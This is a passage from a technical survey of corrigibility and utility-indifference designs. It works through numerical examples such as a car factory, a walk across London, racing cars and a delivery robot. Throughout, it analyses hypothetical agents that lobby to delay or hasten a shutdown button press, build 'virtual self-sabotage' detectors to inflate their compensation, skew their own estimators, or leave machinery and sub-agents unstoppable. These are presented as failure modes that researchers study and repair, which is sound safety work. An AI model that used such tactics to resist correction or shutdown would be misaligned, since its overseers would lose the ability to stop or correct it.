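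The second part of D prevents the agent from gaining by a round trip. Suppose there is no bet, and the agent switches to certainty about heads and back again before its goal changes. Its compensation is then 0, as if it had never switched. But when it switches back, it receives a correction of 1, calculated with the estimator that is certain of heads, to make up for the compensation it is giving up. Unless the first correction subtracts this later one, the agent gains 1 from the round trip.

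Armstrong's first version of the idea, in *Double Corrigibility*, was simpler. It fixed the agent's total compensation at whatever the agent would have expected without changing its estimator. Armstrong soon replaced it with a version that recalculates the compensation, which has one advantage in particular. Suppose a new estimator would help the agent earn 3 more under U_S but no more under U_N. Under the first version, the agent keeps the extra 3, which gives it a reason to prepare for its new goal in advance. Under the later version, the compensation falls by 3, so the agent judges the new estimator only by what it would do for U_N.

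Both versions require the estimator to make sensible predictions about itself and about any estimator that might replace it. The correction removes only the advantages that the present estimator can predict.

### Estimators that need no correction

Armstrong also identified a case in which ordinary compensation is enough. He calls a series of estimators sequentially unbiased if, for every quantity X and any later estimator j,

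E_i[E_j[X]] = E_i[X].

In other words, the average of what the agent expects to believe later must equal what it believes now.

Suppose the agent can test the coin before its goal changes. The test is equally likely to raise its probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2, so the average is still 0.5. The compensation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 after a rise and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 after a fall. These average to 0, which is what the agent would have received without the test.

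Now suppose the test is biased and leaves the agent's probability at either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal chances. The average probability is 0.6, and the compensation is either 0.6 or −0.2, for an average of 0.2. The agent would give up almost 0.2 to take a test it knows is misleading.

The unbiased test can still be useful to an agent that can also take the bet. The agent will bet only if the test lowers its probability of heads to 0.2, when the bet is worth 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4. That happens half the time, so the bet adds 0.7 on average, compared with 0.5 without the test. This gives the agent a reason to learn more about the coin, but not to prefer one answer.

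Armstrong proves that D is always zero for sequentially unbiased estimators. He starts with the last change of estimator before a change of goal, where there are no later corrections, and works backwards. The proof for Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward relies on the same property. An ideal reasoner that updates only on evidence has this property automatically. The danger comes from agents that can rewrite their estimators, or that can predict the direction in which their approximations err.

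Outside this special case, it is unclear whether D is always well defined. Each correction depends on all the later ones, and Armstrong did not fully address whether these sums converge, leaving that for another post. He noted that they do converge in some cases, such as when utilities are bounded and only finitely many changes of goal and estimator are possible.

A rough calculation shows why an endless series of changes is harder. Let K be the most that the compensation terms can contribute to a correction, B the largest possible correction, and γ the discount per step. If there could be a correction at every later step, then

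B ≤ K + B × γ / (1 − γ).

This limits B only if γ is below one half. With the discount of 0.9 used in the car factory, the later corrections could together weigh nine times as much as a single correction. The corrections might still converge, but this simple argument can't prove it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke require every calculation to use the agent's own model of the world, so the compensation depends on the agent's beliefs and the agent has a reason to influence them. Designers could instead use a fixed estimator that the agent cannot touch, but even a small error in their estimate let the wristband robot go back to cheating. Double indifference addresses the agent's incentive to influence its beliefs by using the ones it holds before it changes its estimator.

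*Corrigibility Transformation* relies on timing instead. Its agent is also rewarded according to its own predictions, so it could gain by distorting them. But the agent receives the reward after choosing an action and before carrying it out. An action that alters the agent's beliefs therefore comes too late to affect the reward for it, and the agent is myopic, so it does not care about later rewards.

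### Virtual self-sabotage

The agent in Holtman's model cannot rewrite its estimator, because the machinery that predicts and plans lies outside the modelled world. Holtman extends the model to agents that learn to predict from experience, and expects his results to hold for them too if the agents' predictions are consistent enough. A learner with a predictable bias might still seek out experiences that raise its compensation, much like the agent with the misleading test.

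Even an agent that predicts perfectly can exploit Holtman's correction function, f_c. This function subtracts what a hypothetical agent with only the shutdown goal R_S in its core would earn after the button press.

Holtman noticed the problem because he could not complete his proof without condition C3, under which the world does not react to which reward function is in the core. He asked whether an agent could deliberately make C3 false and gain by it. In a strategy he calls virtual self-sabotage, the agent could build a device with a sensor that reads its reward function. If the sensor detects R_S, the device slows or stops electric car production. The core in the real factory contains the full reward function R, so the device never activates there. It activates only in the calculation of the hypothetical agent's earnings, which lowers the amount subtracted and raises the compensation.

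When people press the button at the end of step 6, an agent with f_c normally expects 86.5 from electric cars and 86.5 in compensation. If the device would stop electric production completely, the hypothetical agent earns nothing, and the compensation rises to 173.0. The real agent still earns 86.5 from its electric cars, so its total rises from 173.0 to 259.5. The increase is worth about 57 when discounted back to step 3, and building the device takes one step of production, worth 20.

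The agent would gain nothing from ordinary sabotage, because if it wrecked the electric assembly line outright, its own earnings after the press would fall by as much as the amount subtracted. The device therefore has to distinguish between the two agents.

In Holtman's simulations, the agent could build the device at step 3 and did so at all five lobbying powers he reports. It also lobbied to have the button pressed earlier.

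| Lobbying power | Rounds of lobbying | Press comes at the end of step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

Without the device, the press came at the end of step 6. An earlier press brings the extra compensation sooner and lengthens the period over which the hypothetical agent loses production. If the device stops production completely, a press one step earlier is worth another 10 to the agent, while a round of lobbying loses it 2. At a power of 1.5, the press comes in the same step in which the agent builds the device.

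Although the sabotage is virtual, the device is real, and it would stop people's factory if they later replaced the agent's reward function with R_S alone.

### Shielding the core

Holtman first considers making the device impossible to build, or at least making it require a lot of resources. After the press, agents with R and R_S behave identically, so a sensor can only tell them apart by detecting the physical form of the reward function, or the calculations made with it, inside the agent's core. Designers could therefore shield the core and surround it with noise generators that mask electromagnetic signals, sound and even gravitational effects. They would also penalise the agent for interfering with a safety zone around the core and this equipment. Unless someone discovers new physics, building a detector outside the zone would then use more resources than the agent could gain from it.

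The agent could also try to affect the other term in f_c, which is the value assigned to a hypothetical agent that has only the normal goal and keeps building petrol cars after the press. Shielding cannot hide this agent, because its behaviour reveals what it is. Holtman points out that the real agent has no reason to sabotage it, since that would reduce the compensation. Helping it would increase the compensation, but if the help depends only on what the agent does, an agent with just the normal goal would value that help equally, so the corrected agent is still behaving as the proof requires.

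An imperfect predictor creates a bigger problem for shielding. If the agent's theory of physics is wrong, it might believe that some detector could read the core through the shield. The detector would not have to work in reality, because the hypothetical agent exists only in the real agent's calculations, where the sabotage succeeds if the real agent believes it would. Holtman did not find shielding very satisfying, and looked for a way to make the detector logically impossible inside the calculation.

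### Leaving nothing to detect

His improved function, f_cT, keeps R in the core of the hypothetical agents too. They differ from the real agent only in how they interpret it. Holtman defines two rules for translating whatever reward function r an agent finds in its core:

- TN(r) is R_N′ if r is R, and otherwise r itself.
- TS(r) is R_S if r is R, and otherwise r itself.

An agent that follows TS finds R in its core but acts as if it had found R_S. One that follows TN acts as if it had found R_N′, the normal goal with its safety term. The new compensation is

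f_cT(rx) = V^TN(R_N′, rx) − V^TS(R_S, rx),

where V^TN and V^TS are the totals these two agents would earn. With f_c, Holtman replaced the contents of the core in each term. Here both terms start from rx, the state that actually holds after the press.

A device that looks for R_S now finds R in the real factory and in both calculations, so it never activates. A device that looks for R would stop electric production in all three. The real agent would lose 86.5 from its electric cars, and the amount subtracted would also fall by 86.5. Either way the total at the press is 173.0, and the agent has wasted a step of production. A mistaken theory of physics makes no difference, because even a detector that read the core perfectly would find the same thing in all three cases.

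This does depend on what Holtman's model includes in the world. He had mentioned that a sensor might detect the core's calculations as well as the stored function. His model treats the stored function as physical but leaves the calculations outside the world, so it cannot include a sensor that detects them.

The new function also simplifies the proof. The old proof needed C2 and C3 to ensure that exchanging one reward function for another in the core changed neither the rewards nor what happened next. With f_cT, Holtman never makes the exchange, so he can drop both conditions. He keeps his rule for breaking ties and a form of C1, which he calls CC1. CC1 requires that whenever R is in the core, the corrected agent, the TN agent and the TS agent all choose actions that are certain to leave R there.

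The improvement makes the result harder to interpret. Holtman originally showed that before the button press, the agent acts like one with only the normal goal in its core. He now shows that it acts like an agent that pursues the normal goal but has R in its core. These two agents could behave differently if the world reacts to what is in the core, for instance if people treat them differently. CC1 also fails if a hostile force can make the agent lose its reward function. Holtman says that nobody yet understands well how the improved agent would behave in that case.

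*Corrigibility Transformation* objects that Holtman's approach must leave the agent and the shutdown signals out of the world it models. That seems only partly right, since Holtman's world contains the button and the agent's reward function, but not the agent's planning machinery. The newer paper's claim that its design does not reduce performance also relies on a condition much like C3, which is that agents that take the same action must get the same outcome, whatever their goals.

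In his later paper on updating an agent's goals through an input terminal, Holtman again calculates both terms of the compensation from the same physical state. He also shows that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals, if a further condition isolates the terminal from the rest of the world. He found that condition surprisingly difficult to express in ordinary language.

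## Repeated presses and dynamic consistency

Most of the agents discussed so far change their goals once. Armstrong (2019), in *Indifference*, extends compensation to goals that can change at every time step, because people are unlikely to get an agent's goals right in two tries. Holtman points out that a single press also forces designers to write a safe shutdown goal before they switch the agent on. If they can keep updating the agent, it only has to accept each update quickly, and they can write the instructions for stopping it when they know what it is in the middle of doing.

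But compensation that makes an agent indifferent to one change of goal might not do so when another change follows. An agent that expects its new goal to last only ten minutes may have little reason to take that goal seriously, and it may start preparing for the next one.

### One payment for each change

Suppose an agent starts with goal R_0 and people press the button n times. The k-th press replaces R_{k−1} with R_k. Let h be the history up to that press, and let V(R, h) be the most reward the agent could expect from then on if R stayed its goal for good. The payment for the k-th press should be

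C_k = V(R_{k−1}, h) − V(R_k, h).

To see why, start with the last press. Nothing changes after it, so the agent pursues R_n and expects V(R_n, h). With the payment, its total from then on is

V(R_n, h) + V(R_{n−1}, h) − V(R_n, h) = V(R_{n−1}, h).

This is what it would have expected if the press had never come.

Before the last press, the agent still has the goal R_{n−1}. If nobody presses the button again, it collects rewards from R_{n−1} until the end. If a press comes at some history h, everything after it is worth V(R_{n−1}, h). An agent certain to keep R_{n−1} for good would calculate the same totals, so the two agents make the same choices. The agent therefore expects V(R_{n−1}, h) from any history h it reaches, and this value already includes the last press and its payment.

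The same argument applies to the press before the last. After it, the agent expects V(R_{n−1}, h), so a compensation of V(R_{n−2}, h) − V(R_{n−1}, h) brings its total to V(R_{n−2}, h). Repeating this step for each earlier press leads back to R_0, so at the start the agent expects exactly what it would expect if its first goal would never change.

To calculate a payment, the agent needs only the values of its old and new goals from its present situation. It ignores later payments and doesn't need to know how many presses will follow or which goals they will bring. But the argument assumes that every later press will also be compensated, and that the agent's present estimates equal the average of its later ones.

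C_k supplies the bonus and penalty for every partial history, which Soares and colleagues had left undeveloped in a footnote. For a partial history h, the bonus is V(R_{k−1}, h) and the penalty is V(R_k, h). The agent can work out these amounts for whatever history it has reached, so nobody has to list them in advance.

Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* already contains a version of this. At each change, the agent keeps all its earlier corrections as a constant and adds two new expectations, one for the old goal and one for the new. No change alters the total the agent expects, so that total stays equal to the expected value of its first utility function if that function had never changed.

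The 2019 version, which Armstrong developed with Henrik Åslund, calculates a corrective reward at every step, which is zero whenever the goal has stayed the same. His proof works backwards from the end of an episode of fixed length, so nobody needs to know the number of presses. For an agent that runs forever, his definitions require bounded rewards and a discount. Rewards far enough in the future then add almost nothing to the total, so the same argument can start from some distant step.

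### A walk across London

In 2025, a LessWrong commenter argued that press-time compensation already solves the problem of switching between two goals. In the commenter's example, Bob is walking across London to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a radio transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and a payment keeps his expected reward the same.

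Suppose Alice presses the button when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral. He would have lost £20 on the way to the bridge and will now lose £30, so he receives £10. His expected total from this moment is −30 + 10 = −20 pounds, the same as before the press.

The example can be extended to a second press. Bob walks towards the cathedral for ten minutes, which leaves him 20 minutes from the cathedral and 28 from the bridge. Alice now presses again and sends him back to the bridge. The rule pays him −20 − (−28) = 8 pounds. He walks for 10 + 28 = 38 minutes altogether and receives £18, so his total is

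−38 + 10 + 8 = −20.

He made a long detour and ended up with what he had first expected.

This works only if the second payment is calculated from his new position. From his old position, the cathedral was ten minutes further away than the bridge, so a payment calculated from there would charge him £10 for changing back to the bridge. His total would then be −38 + 10 − 10 = −38. Without the second press he would have finished at −20, so he would pay up to £18 to prevent it. With no second payment, he would finish at −28 and would still have a reason to resist the press.

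If Bob knows from the start that Alice will press twice, both mistakes also affect what he does earlier. He could ignore the first press and keep walking to the bridge. Suppose that after ten minutes this leaves him 10 minutes from the bridge and 36 minutes from the cathedral. The table gives his total in pounds.

| Payment for the second press | Bob walks towards the cathedral between presses | Bob keeps walking to the bridge |
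|---|---|---|
| Based on his new position | −20 | −36 |
| Based on his old position | −38 | −20 |
| None | −28 | −10 |

With either mistake, Bob does better by ignoring the cathedral. If there is no second payment, he gains from the two presses, because he keeps the £10 for a detour he never makes. With the correct payment, he is charged £26 for being so far from the cathedral when his goal changes back, so heading there is the better plan. The second payment therefore also gives him a reason to pursue the goal the first press gave him.

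But Bob won't prepare for a press. He would refuse to give up one minute to take a route that passes close to both places, because he will be compensated if his goal changes. After the first press, he is just as unwilling to give up a minute to prepare for Alice changing her mind.

Bob also cannot make money from repeated presses. If Alice presses twice while he stands 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he receives £10 and then loses it. The payments cancel out in the same way over any number of goals, as long as he stays where he is and ends with the goal he began with. But if the device added 50p to every payment by mistake, Bob would gain 50p from one press, and could gain without limit by getting Alice to keep pressing. An agent that can expect many presses therefore has more to gain from a consistent error in its favour.

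### Would Bob bind his later self?

Without compensation, Bob would not be dynamically consistent. If he were sure Alice was about to press, he would pay up to £10 to have his receiver switched off, much as the saver in the economic example pays for an account that locks her money away. With compensation, he expects to lose £20 either way, so he would pay nothing.

The Arbital entry on utility indifference warned that an agent might disapprove of the compensation its future self would use. This is a danger if recalculating the payment replaces the agent's utility function with one it did not expect. Bob's reward can instead include the whole rule from the start, with an amount for every time and place at which a press might come. Someone could work out the payments after the walk, from a record of where he had been. The amount depends on his position, but the rule never changes, so he has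 no reason to object to it beforehand.

This resolves half of the Arbital dilemma. The other half, whether Bob will neglect his second goal before the press, depends on what the payment subtracts.

Suppose that before any press, someone offers Bob a penny to let them tamper with his second goal so that, if Alice presses, he will take detours and need 45 minutes instead of 30 to reach the cathedral.

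Armstrong and O'Rourke subtract what the agent will actually earn under its new goal, given how it will behave. Bob will lose £45, so his payment rises to −20 − (−45) = £25, and his total is −45 + 25 = −£20, the same as without the tampering. Before the press he has no stake in how well his later self does, so he takes the penny.

Holtman subtracts what an agent with an undamaged new goal would earn. Such an agent would reach the cathedral in 30 minutes, so Bob still receives only £10, which does not cover the extra £15, and his total falls to −45 + 10 = −35. If he thinks a press has probability p, he loses 15p pounds on average from the tampering, so he turns down the penny whenever p is above 1 in 1,500.

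Both designs therefore meet the definition of dynamic consistency, since neither gives Bob a reason to give up anything to bind his later self. But Armstrong and O'Rourke's design meets it only weakly, because Bob is indifferent between his later plans and the slightest gain can persuade him to bind himself to a bad one. In Holtman's design, he strictly prefers to keep his second goal intact, so he would damage it only in exchange for a gain that makes up for the loss. Armstrong and O'Rourke's suggestion of subtracting slightly less than the full amount would also give him a small stake in his later success.

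The difference disappears if someone pays Bob to change the city instead of his goal. Suppose he can earn the penny by having a road closed, so that anyone would need 45 minutes to reach the cathedral. An agent with an undamaged goal would also lose £45, so Holtman's formula gives £25 as well.

| What Bob agrees to before the press | Total, Armstrong and O'Rourke | Total, Holtman |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −20 | −20 |
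| Damage to his second goal | −20 | −35 |
| A road closure that delays everyone | −20 | −20 |

Holtman's rule charges Bob for falling short even when nobody has tampered with his goal. If Bob tends to get lost near the cathedral and needs 33 minutes, but the payment assumes 30, a press leaves him £3 worse off, so he has a reason to prevent it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's subtraction avoids this. Armstrong's 2019 rule subtracts the best achievable value, so it behaves like Holtman's on both points.

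With several presses, Armstrong and O'Rourke's compensation lets each successive self sacrifice the next self's goal for a tiny gain in its own. Under Holtman's kind of compensation, even the first self would lose something if the third goal were damaged. But it would lose it only in futures where people press the button twice, so it has less reason to protect goals that lie further ahead.

### Updates through an input terminal

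The agent in Holtman's later paper can accept any number of updates. Its reward function has two layers. The outer "container" function is meant to stay the same for the agent's whole life, and it refers to an inner "payload" function that holds the current goal. Authorised people can upload a new payload through an input terminal.

The terminal sends the agent two signals. One, i, is the current payload, and the other, p, is the payload from one step earlier. If they are the same, the agent receives the ordinary reward from i. If they differ, people have just made an update, and the container adds

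V(p, s) − V(i, s),

where s is the present state of the world and each V is the total that an agent with that payload for good could expect from s. This is the rule for C_k, with p as the old goal and i as the new one. The agent does not need a record of all its past goals, since remembering one step is enough.

This term deducts correspondingly more when the payload gives larger rewards. Without it, the agent would have a reason to manipulate people into uploading a payload with a huge or even infinite reward for every step, and Holtman expects that it would look for loopholes in any penalty for manipulation.

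In Holtman's car factory example, people first tell the agent to stop building petrol cars and later decide that they want them after all. The agent does not interfere, even though more petrol cars increase the risk of runaway global warming. Holtman uses the example to show that the design makes the agent safer but does not protect people from their own decisions.

The payments can be worked out if the second update comes at the end of step 12, say. The first comes at the end of step 6, when the agent receives 86.5 as before. It then builds electric cars for six steps, which are worth 46.9. At the second update, petrol production over the remaining 13 steps is worth 149.2 and electric production would have been worth 74.6, so the agent's payment is 74.6 − 149.2 = −74.6. This leaves 74.6 of the petrol reward, or 39.6 when discounted back to step 7. The total from step 7 onwards is

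86.5 + 46.9 + 39.6 = 173.0,

which is what the agent would have expected from building petrol cars throughout. If the designers had left out the second payment, the agent would have gained another 39.6 from the change back, and would have had a reason to lobby for it. The same omission gave Bob a reason to resist his second press when he was walking to the cathedral, because his second change of goal made him worse off.

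The compensation balances changes to the payload, but it can't remove every reason to influence their timing. Such a reason remains in Holtman's factory, where people conclude that something is broken and sabotage the petrol car machinery if the agent keeps building petrol cars for three steps after an update. The real agent never provokes this attack, because it switches to electric cars at once. But its compensation depends on an imagined future in which it ignores the update and the attack happens.

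In the imagined future after step 6, an agent with no lobbying power builds petrol cars for three steps and electric cars for the remaining 16. Under its old goal, this is worth 113.6 instead of 173.0. A press therefore lowers the value achieved under the old goal, so an agent that can lobby may try to delay it. In Holtman's simulations, the agent lobbied at powers from 0.4 to 0.8, but not at 0.3 or below, or at 1 or above.

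The lower limit arises because lobbying with too little power loses more than the delay is worth. If nobody lobbies after the update, delaying it by one step is worth about 6.6 at step 6. At a power of 0.3, this would take more than three rounds of lobbying, and each round loses 2. The upper limit seems to come from lobbying in the imagined future. At a power of 1 or more, a single round in that future delays the attack by at least a full step, so the imagined agent can wait until after the update and still hold off the attack until the factory closes. With less power, the attack keeps getting closer however much the agent lobbies, so the agent does better by starting before the update.

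Holtman finds it encouraging that the lobbying stops at high power, but he is unsure whether designers could completely suppress this remaining incentive in real cases. The backward induction still holds in this factory, because an agent that was going to keep its current goal would also lobby.

### Agents that interrupt each other

Compensating each agent for changes to its own goal may not be enough when several agents share a world. In an example that Armstrong adapted from earlier work, two self-driving cars train on a cold track for a race in the tropics. When a car skids on ice, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it. They do not want it to learn to avoid ice, because the race will have none.

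The second car learns that it can force the first one onto the ice. The first car is indifferent because the compensation makes up for its loss, but the second gains because its rival has slowed down. Eventually the first car learns the same tactic.

Armstrong's solution is to compensate every agent whenever any agent's goal changes. Suppose a win is worth 1, and the second car has a 40% chance of winning. If it forces its rival onto the ice, it is certain to win. The corrective rewards are then

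- 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 for the first car, which had a 60% chance and gets no reward while its controllers are braking it;
- 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 for the second car.

Neither car now expects to gain or lose from the trick. But to calculate these amounts, the designers need to know what all the other agents want and how they will behave. A commenter on the post noted that a new agent joining later could break the balance, and that designers who can compute another agent's reward may also be able to hijack that agent. Armstrong's proof also assumes that the agents share some definition of optimal behaviour, which is hard to choose when each agent's best action depends on what the others do.

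### Interruptions while an agent is learning

The controllers of the racing cars worried about what interruptions would teach the cars. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem for agents that people interrupt repeatedly during training. An interruption temporarily changes the agent's policy, for example by making it stop, but doesn't change its goal. *All the indifference designs*, a survey of indifference proposals, notes that changes of policy and changes of reward can be treated in much the same way.

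*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) summarises their definition. An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't prevent it from learning a policy that would eventually collect the best possible reward if the interruptions stopped. Whether an agent meets this standard depends on how it learns, as two common methods show.

Both methods keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes that action, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning updates the estimate to

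(1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b)],

where α is the learning rate, γ is the discount, and the maximum is over all the actions b available in s′. Sarsa, named after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action, updates it to

(1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the action the agent takes next.

A delivery robot can go down a corridor or take another route worth 8. Carrying on from the corridor is worth 10, stopping there is worth 0, and entering it brings no immediate reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the corridor is worth 9, which the robot estimates correctly. Its learning rate is 0.5.

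Suppose a person stops the robot in the corridor. Q-learning still uses the value of the best action available there, so the new estimate is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sarsa uses the value of the stop that the person imposed and gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0 = 4.5. The Sarsa robot has now learned to prefer the other route because it was interrupted in the corridor, although the corridor is still the better way to do its job.

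Armstrong and O'Rourke derive the repair from their general formula for compensation, which here is the value of the update under the agent's own policy minus its value under the interruption. For Q-learning the two are equal, so the correction is zero. For Sarsa it is

αγ × [Q(s′, a_own) − Q(s′, a_forced)],

where a_own is the action the agent would have taken and a_forced is the one the interruption made it take. In the corridor this equals 0.5 × 0.9 × (10 − 0) = 4.5, which brings the estimate back to 9. The agent can make the same correction at every interruption, without predicting how many more there will be.

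Even Q-learning is safe only if the agent explores enough. If people stopped the robot every time it entered the corridor, it would never find out what was at the other end. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let interruptions take effect only with a certain probability, which starts low enough for the agent to keep learning and approaches 1 over time. As a result, the robot will sometimes carry on early in training when a person tries to stop it.

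## Getting the agent to preserve its ability to shut down

An agent can accept every press of the button and still be unable to stop much of what it has started. If it has built machines that ignore shutdown commands, changing its own goal will not stop them. Compensation removes the agent's reason to prepare for a press along with its reason to resist one.

### Why the loss cancels

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent at the start of a construction project, writing the software for its heavy machinery. It could program the machinery to stop safely when somebody presses the button. Suppose the project is worth 100 under U_N and adding this stop function takes time worth 1. After a press, U_S is 0 if the machinery stops and −50 if it keeps running.

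Theorem 6 of their paper covers any choice in which one action is better by ε under U_N if no press comes, and another is better by δ under U_S if a press does come. The agent takes the action that is better under U_N, however small ε is and however large δ is, because by Theorem 4 it ranks its first actions only by the U_N it expects without a press. In the example, ε is 1 and δ is 50, so the agent leaves out the stop function.

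The agent can foresee the loss of 50, but its compensation makes up for it. After a press, its total without the stop function is

−50 + 100 − (−50) = 100,

and its total with the stop function is

0 + 99 − 0 = 99.

So even if people press the button and the machinery runs on, the agent ends up 1 ahead.

Computing the compensation at the time of the press does not help, because the damage lowers U_S, which the agent receives as a reward and then has subtracted again, whenever the compensation is calculated. The formula Holtman uses protects the code for the shutdown goal, but the hypothetical agent in it would face the same runaway machinery and would also score −50.

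Soares and colleagues expected this failure to be harder to fix than managing the news, because it seems central to the balancing technique. It also exposes a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser until the button is pressed cannot give up any U_N for a stop function, but it may have to do so to meet the fourth requirement. Designers therefore have to decide how much U_N the agent should give up. They can't tell it to put preserving shutdown above everything else, because it might then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

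### A minimum score for shutdown

Holtman tested the problem in his car factory by adding a fault that disables electric car production from step 10. The agent can prevent the fault at step 3 by building one petrol car fewer, which loses it 2 in utility. People press the button at the end of step 6, so the fault leaves the agent only three steps to build electric cars. This reduces the value of electric car production, measured at the time of the press, from 86.5 to 27.1.

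Unlike an agent with no correction, an agent with Holtman's press-time compensation, f_c, does not prevent the fault. It builds electric cars for three steps after the press and then nothing for the remaining 16. The fault reduces its utility from electric cars by 59.4, but its compensation rises by the same amount.

Holtman concludes that the original list needs a sixth requirement, that the agent should have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators it will need for a minimally successful shutdown. (Actuators are the parts through which an agent acts on the world.) To meet this requirement, he adds a safety term to the normal goal:

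g_c = −10,000 if V(R_S, R_S x) < 5, and 0 otherwise.

Here V(R_S, R_S x) is what an agent with only the shutdown goal would earn if it took over in the current state. The threshold of 5 is half the value of one step's electric production.

The penalty applies both before the button is pressed and in the imagined future that determines the compensation, where the agent still pursues its normal goal. The penalty is therefore the same whenever the button is pressed, and it gives the agent no reason to lobby. In the fault example, the whole penalty falls in the imagined future. With production disabled, the agent would lose 10,000 in each of the last 16 steps, which would lower its compensation by about 59,000, so it gives up the petrol car instead.

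But g_c protects only the minimum. If the fault merely halved electric production, an agent with the shutdown goal could still earn 5 in the last step, so the penalty would never apply. The corrected agent would not give up even one petrol car to prevent this fault, although the fault would reduce the value of shutdown by 29.7.

In another simulation, the agent can build a second assembly line at step 3. A sub-agent runs this line, which makes only petrol cars. The agent can choose a sub-agent that stops on command or one that never stops, and both use the same resources.

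| Agent | Sub-agent it builds | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Stops on command | For delay |
| f_c | Indifferent | None |
| f_c and g_c | Stops on command | None |
| 0.9 × f_c | Stops on command | Two rounds for delay |

An unstoppable line would lose 20 per step under R_S, while the agent could earn only 10 per step from electric cars. This would put the total below the threshold, so g_c rules the line out. But the agent with g_c still does no more than it has to. A stop command takes one step to work, so the uncorrected agent sends it just before the press. The agent with g_c sends it afterwards, and the second line builds another ten petrol cars.

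The safety term also does not cover sub-agents that work on only part of a task. Suppose the second line makes petrol engines instead of whole cars. R_S counts only finished cars, so an engine line that cannot be stopped does not lower the score, and none of the four agents has a reason to give it a stop function.

Holtman expects capable agents to build controllable sub-agents anyway, because in an unpredictable world they may need to give them new tasks. He relies on this to conclude that his agent meets the fourth requirement. The argument seems weak for a corrected agent, whose interest in control comes from its normal goal. If it is sure that it will want engines for as long as it pursues that goal, it has no use for an off switch on the engine line.

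Holtman also suggests that society could make components with built-in stop functions the cheapest to buy, or that designers could penalise any unstoppable sub-agent directly. A penalty would require definitions of "sub-agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. Holtman imagines that the agent has founded and subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building engines for the agent's cars. After someone presses the stop button, the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether the agent should also disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money. He thinks property rights might be a good starting point for deciding what the agent has to stop.

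### Compensating for nine tenths of the loss

The last agent in the table receives only 0.9 times the usual compensation. Let V_N be what it could earn by continuing with its normal goal and V_S what it will earn under its shutdown goal. After a press, it expects

V_S + 0.9 × (V_N − V_S) = 0.9V_N + 0.1V_S.

A tenth of the shutdown value now remains. At the time of the press, V_S is 66.5 with the stoppable line and −86.5 with the unstoppable one. The difference is 153, so the agent is better off by a tenth of that, 15.3, with the stoppable line.

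But the agent is now worse off if people press the button. With the stoppable line, it expects 318.0 from step 7 onwards if they press it on time, and 346.0 if they never press it. It lobbies twice to delay the press from the end of step 6 to the end of step 8, which gains it about 1.9 after subtracting the lost production.

Choosing a different fraction does not solve this. If the agent receives a fraction c of its compensation, it keeps a share 1 − c of the shutdown value and loses (1 − c) × (V_N − V_S) when the button is pressed. Making the agent care more about shutdown therefore also gives it more reason to delay the press, unless V_N and V_S happen to be equal. Armstrong and O'Rourke's suggestion of shrinking only the subtracted term has a similar drawback, because the agent then gains from a press whenever V_S is positive.

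### Fixing the weights in advance

The agent with reduced compensation lobbies because it gets the mixture 0.9V_N + 0.1V_S only if people press the button. A designer can avoid this by using such a mixture to score every action, whether or not a press comes:

q × E[U_S | do(press)] + (1 − q) × E[U_N | do(no press)].

The designer sets q in advance. Persuading people not to press the button changes neither term, so the agent has no reason to try.

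In the construction example, with q = 0.1, leaving out the stop function scores 0.1 × (−50) + 0.9 × 100 = 85. Adding it scores 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 99 = 89.1. The agent gains 5 from a better shutdown and loses 0.9 from the delay, so it adds the stop function. It would give up to about 5.6 of U_N to do so.

| Design | No stop function | Stop function |
|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | 100 | 99 |
| 0.9 × compensation, no press | 100 | 99 |
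| 0.9 × compensation, press | 85 | 89.1 |
| Fixed weights, q = 0.1 | 85 | 89.1 |

The idea goes back to a LessWrong discussion in October 2014. Before the 2015 paper was published, Soares presented it there in *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*, posted under his username (So8res, 2014). Several readers proposed repairs in the comments. One repair amounted to maximising E[U_N | no press] + E[U_S | press]. Another reader objected that this agent would arrange a button press after news that was bad for U_N and prevent one after news that was bad for U_S.

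The first reader then proposed that the agent should plan as if it would have to shut down with a fixed probability, whatever it observed. Soares rewrote this with causal interventions and pointed out that choosing the probability amounts to choosing the scale of U_S, because doubling the odds of a press has the same effect as doubling U_S.

So the agent acts on q whatever the real chance of a press is. In the example, it will give up 5 to avoid an expected loss of 0.05 if the real chance is one in a thousand, but it will refuse to give up 6 to avoid an expected loss of 45 if the real chance is 90%.

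The reader who proposed the fixed probability also noted that an agent might decide it had to take over the world to save it, and build an army of sub-agents without stop functions because the stakes under U_N were so high. Scaling up U_S would prevent this, but U_S would then dominate the agent's smaller decisions. The reader hoped that a well-designed U_S would penalise large failures more than small ones.

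Soares thought the method seemed to meet all five requirements but expected it to have hidden flaws, and Armstrong soon found one. Suppose people are certain to press the button, and someone offers the agent a deal in which it pays 1 now and gets 2 back if the button is not pressed. The agent is sure to lose 1. But its U_N term is calculated as if the button were not pressed, so it expects −1 + 2 = 1 and accepts. Soares replied that the agent would refuse if the payout depended on whether people physically pressed the button, since it could still foresee that they would. He agreed that others could exploit the agent if the payout depended on the button setting that the formula overrides.

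The hidden die in Taylor's 2016 post, *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, is a physical version of the same idea. With equal weights, the agent gathers resources before the button press and delays important decisions until it knows which goal it will have, whereas an agent with compensation ignores that uncertainty.

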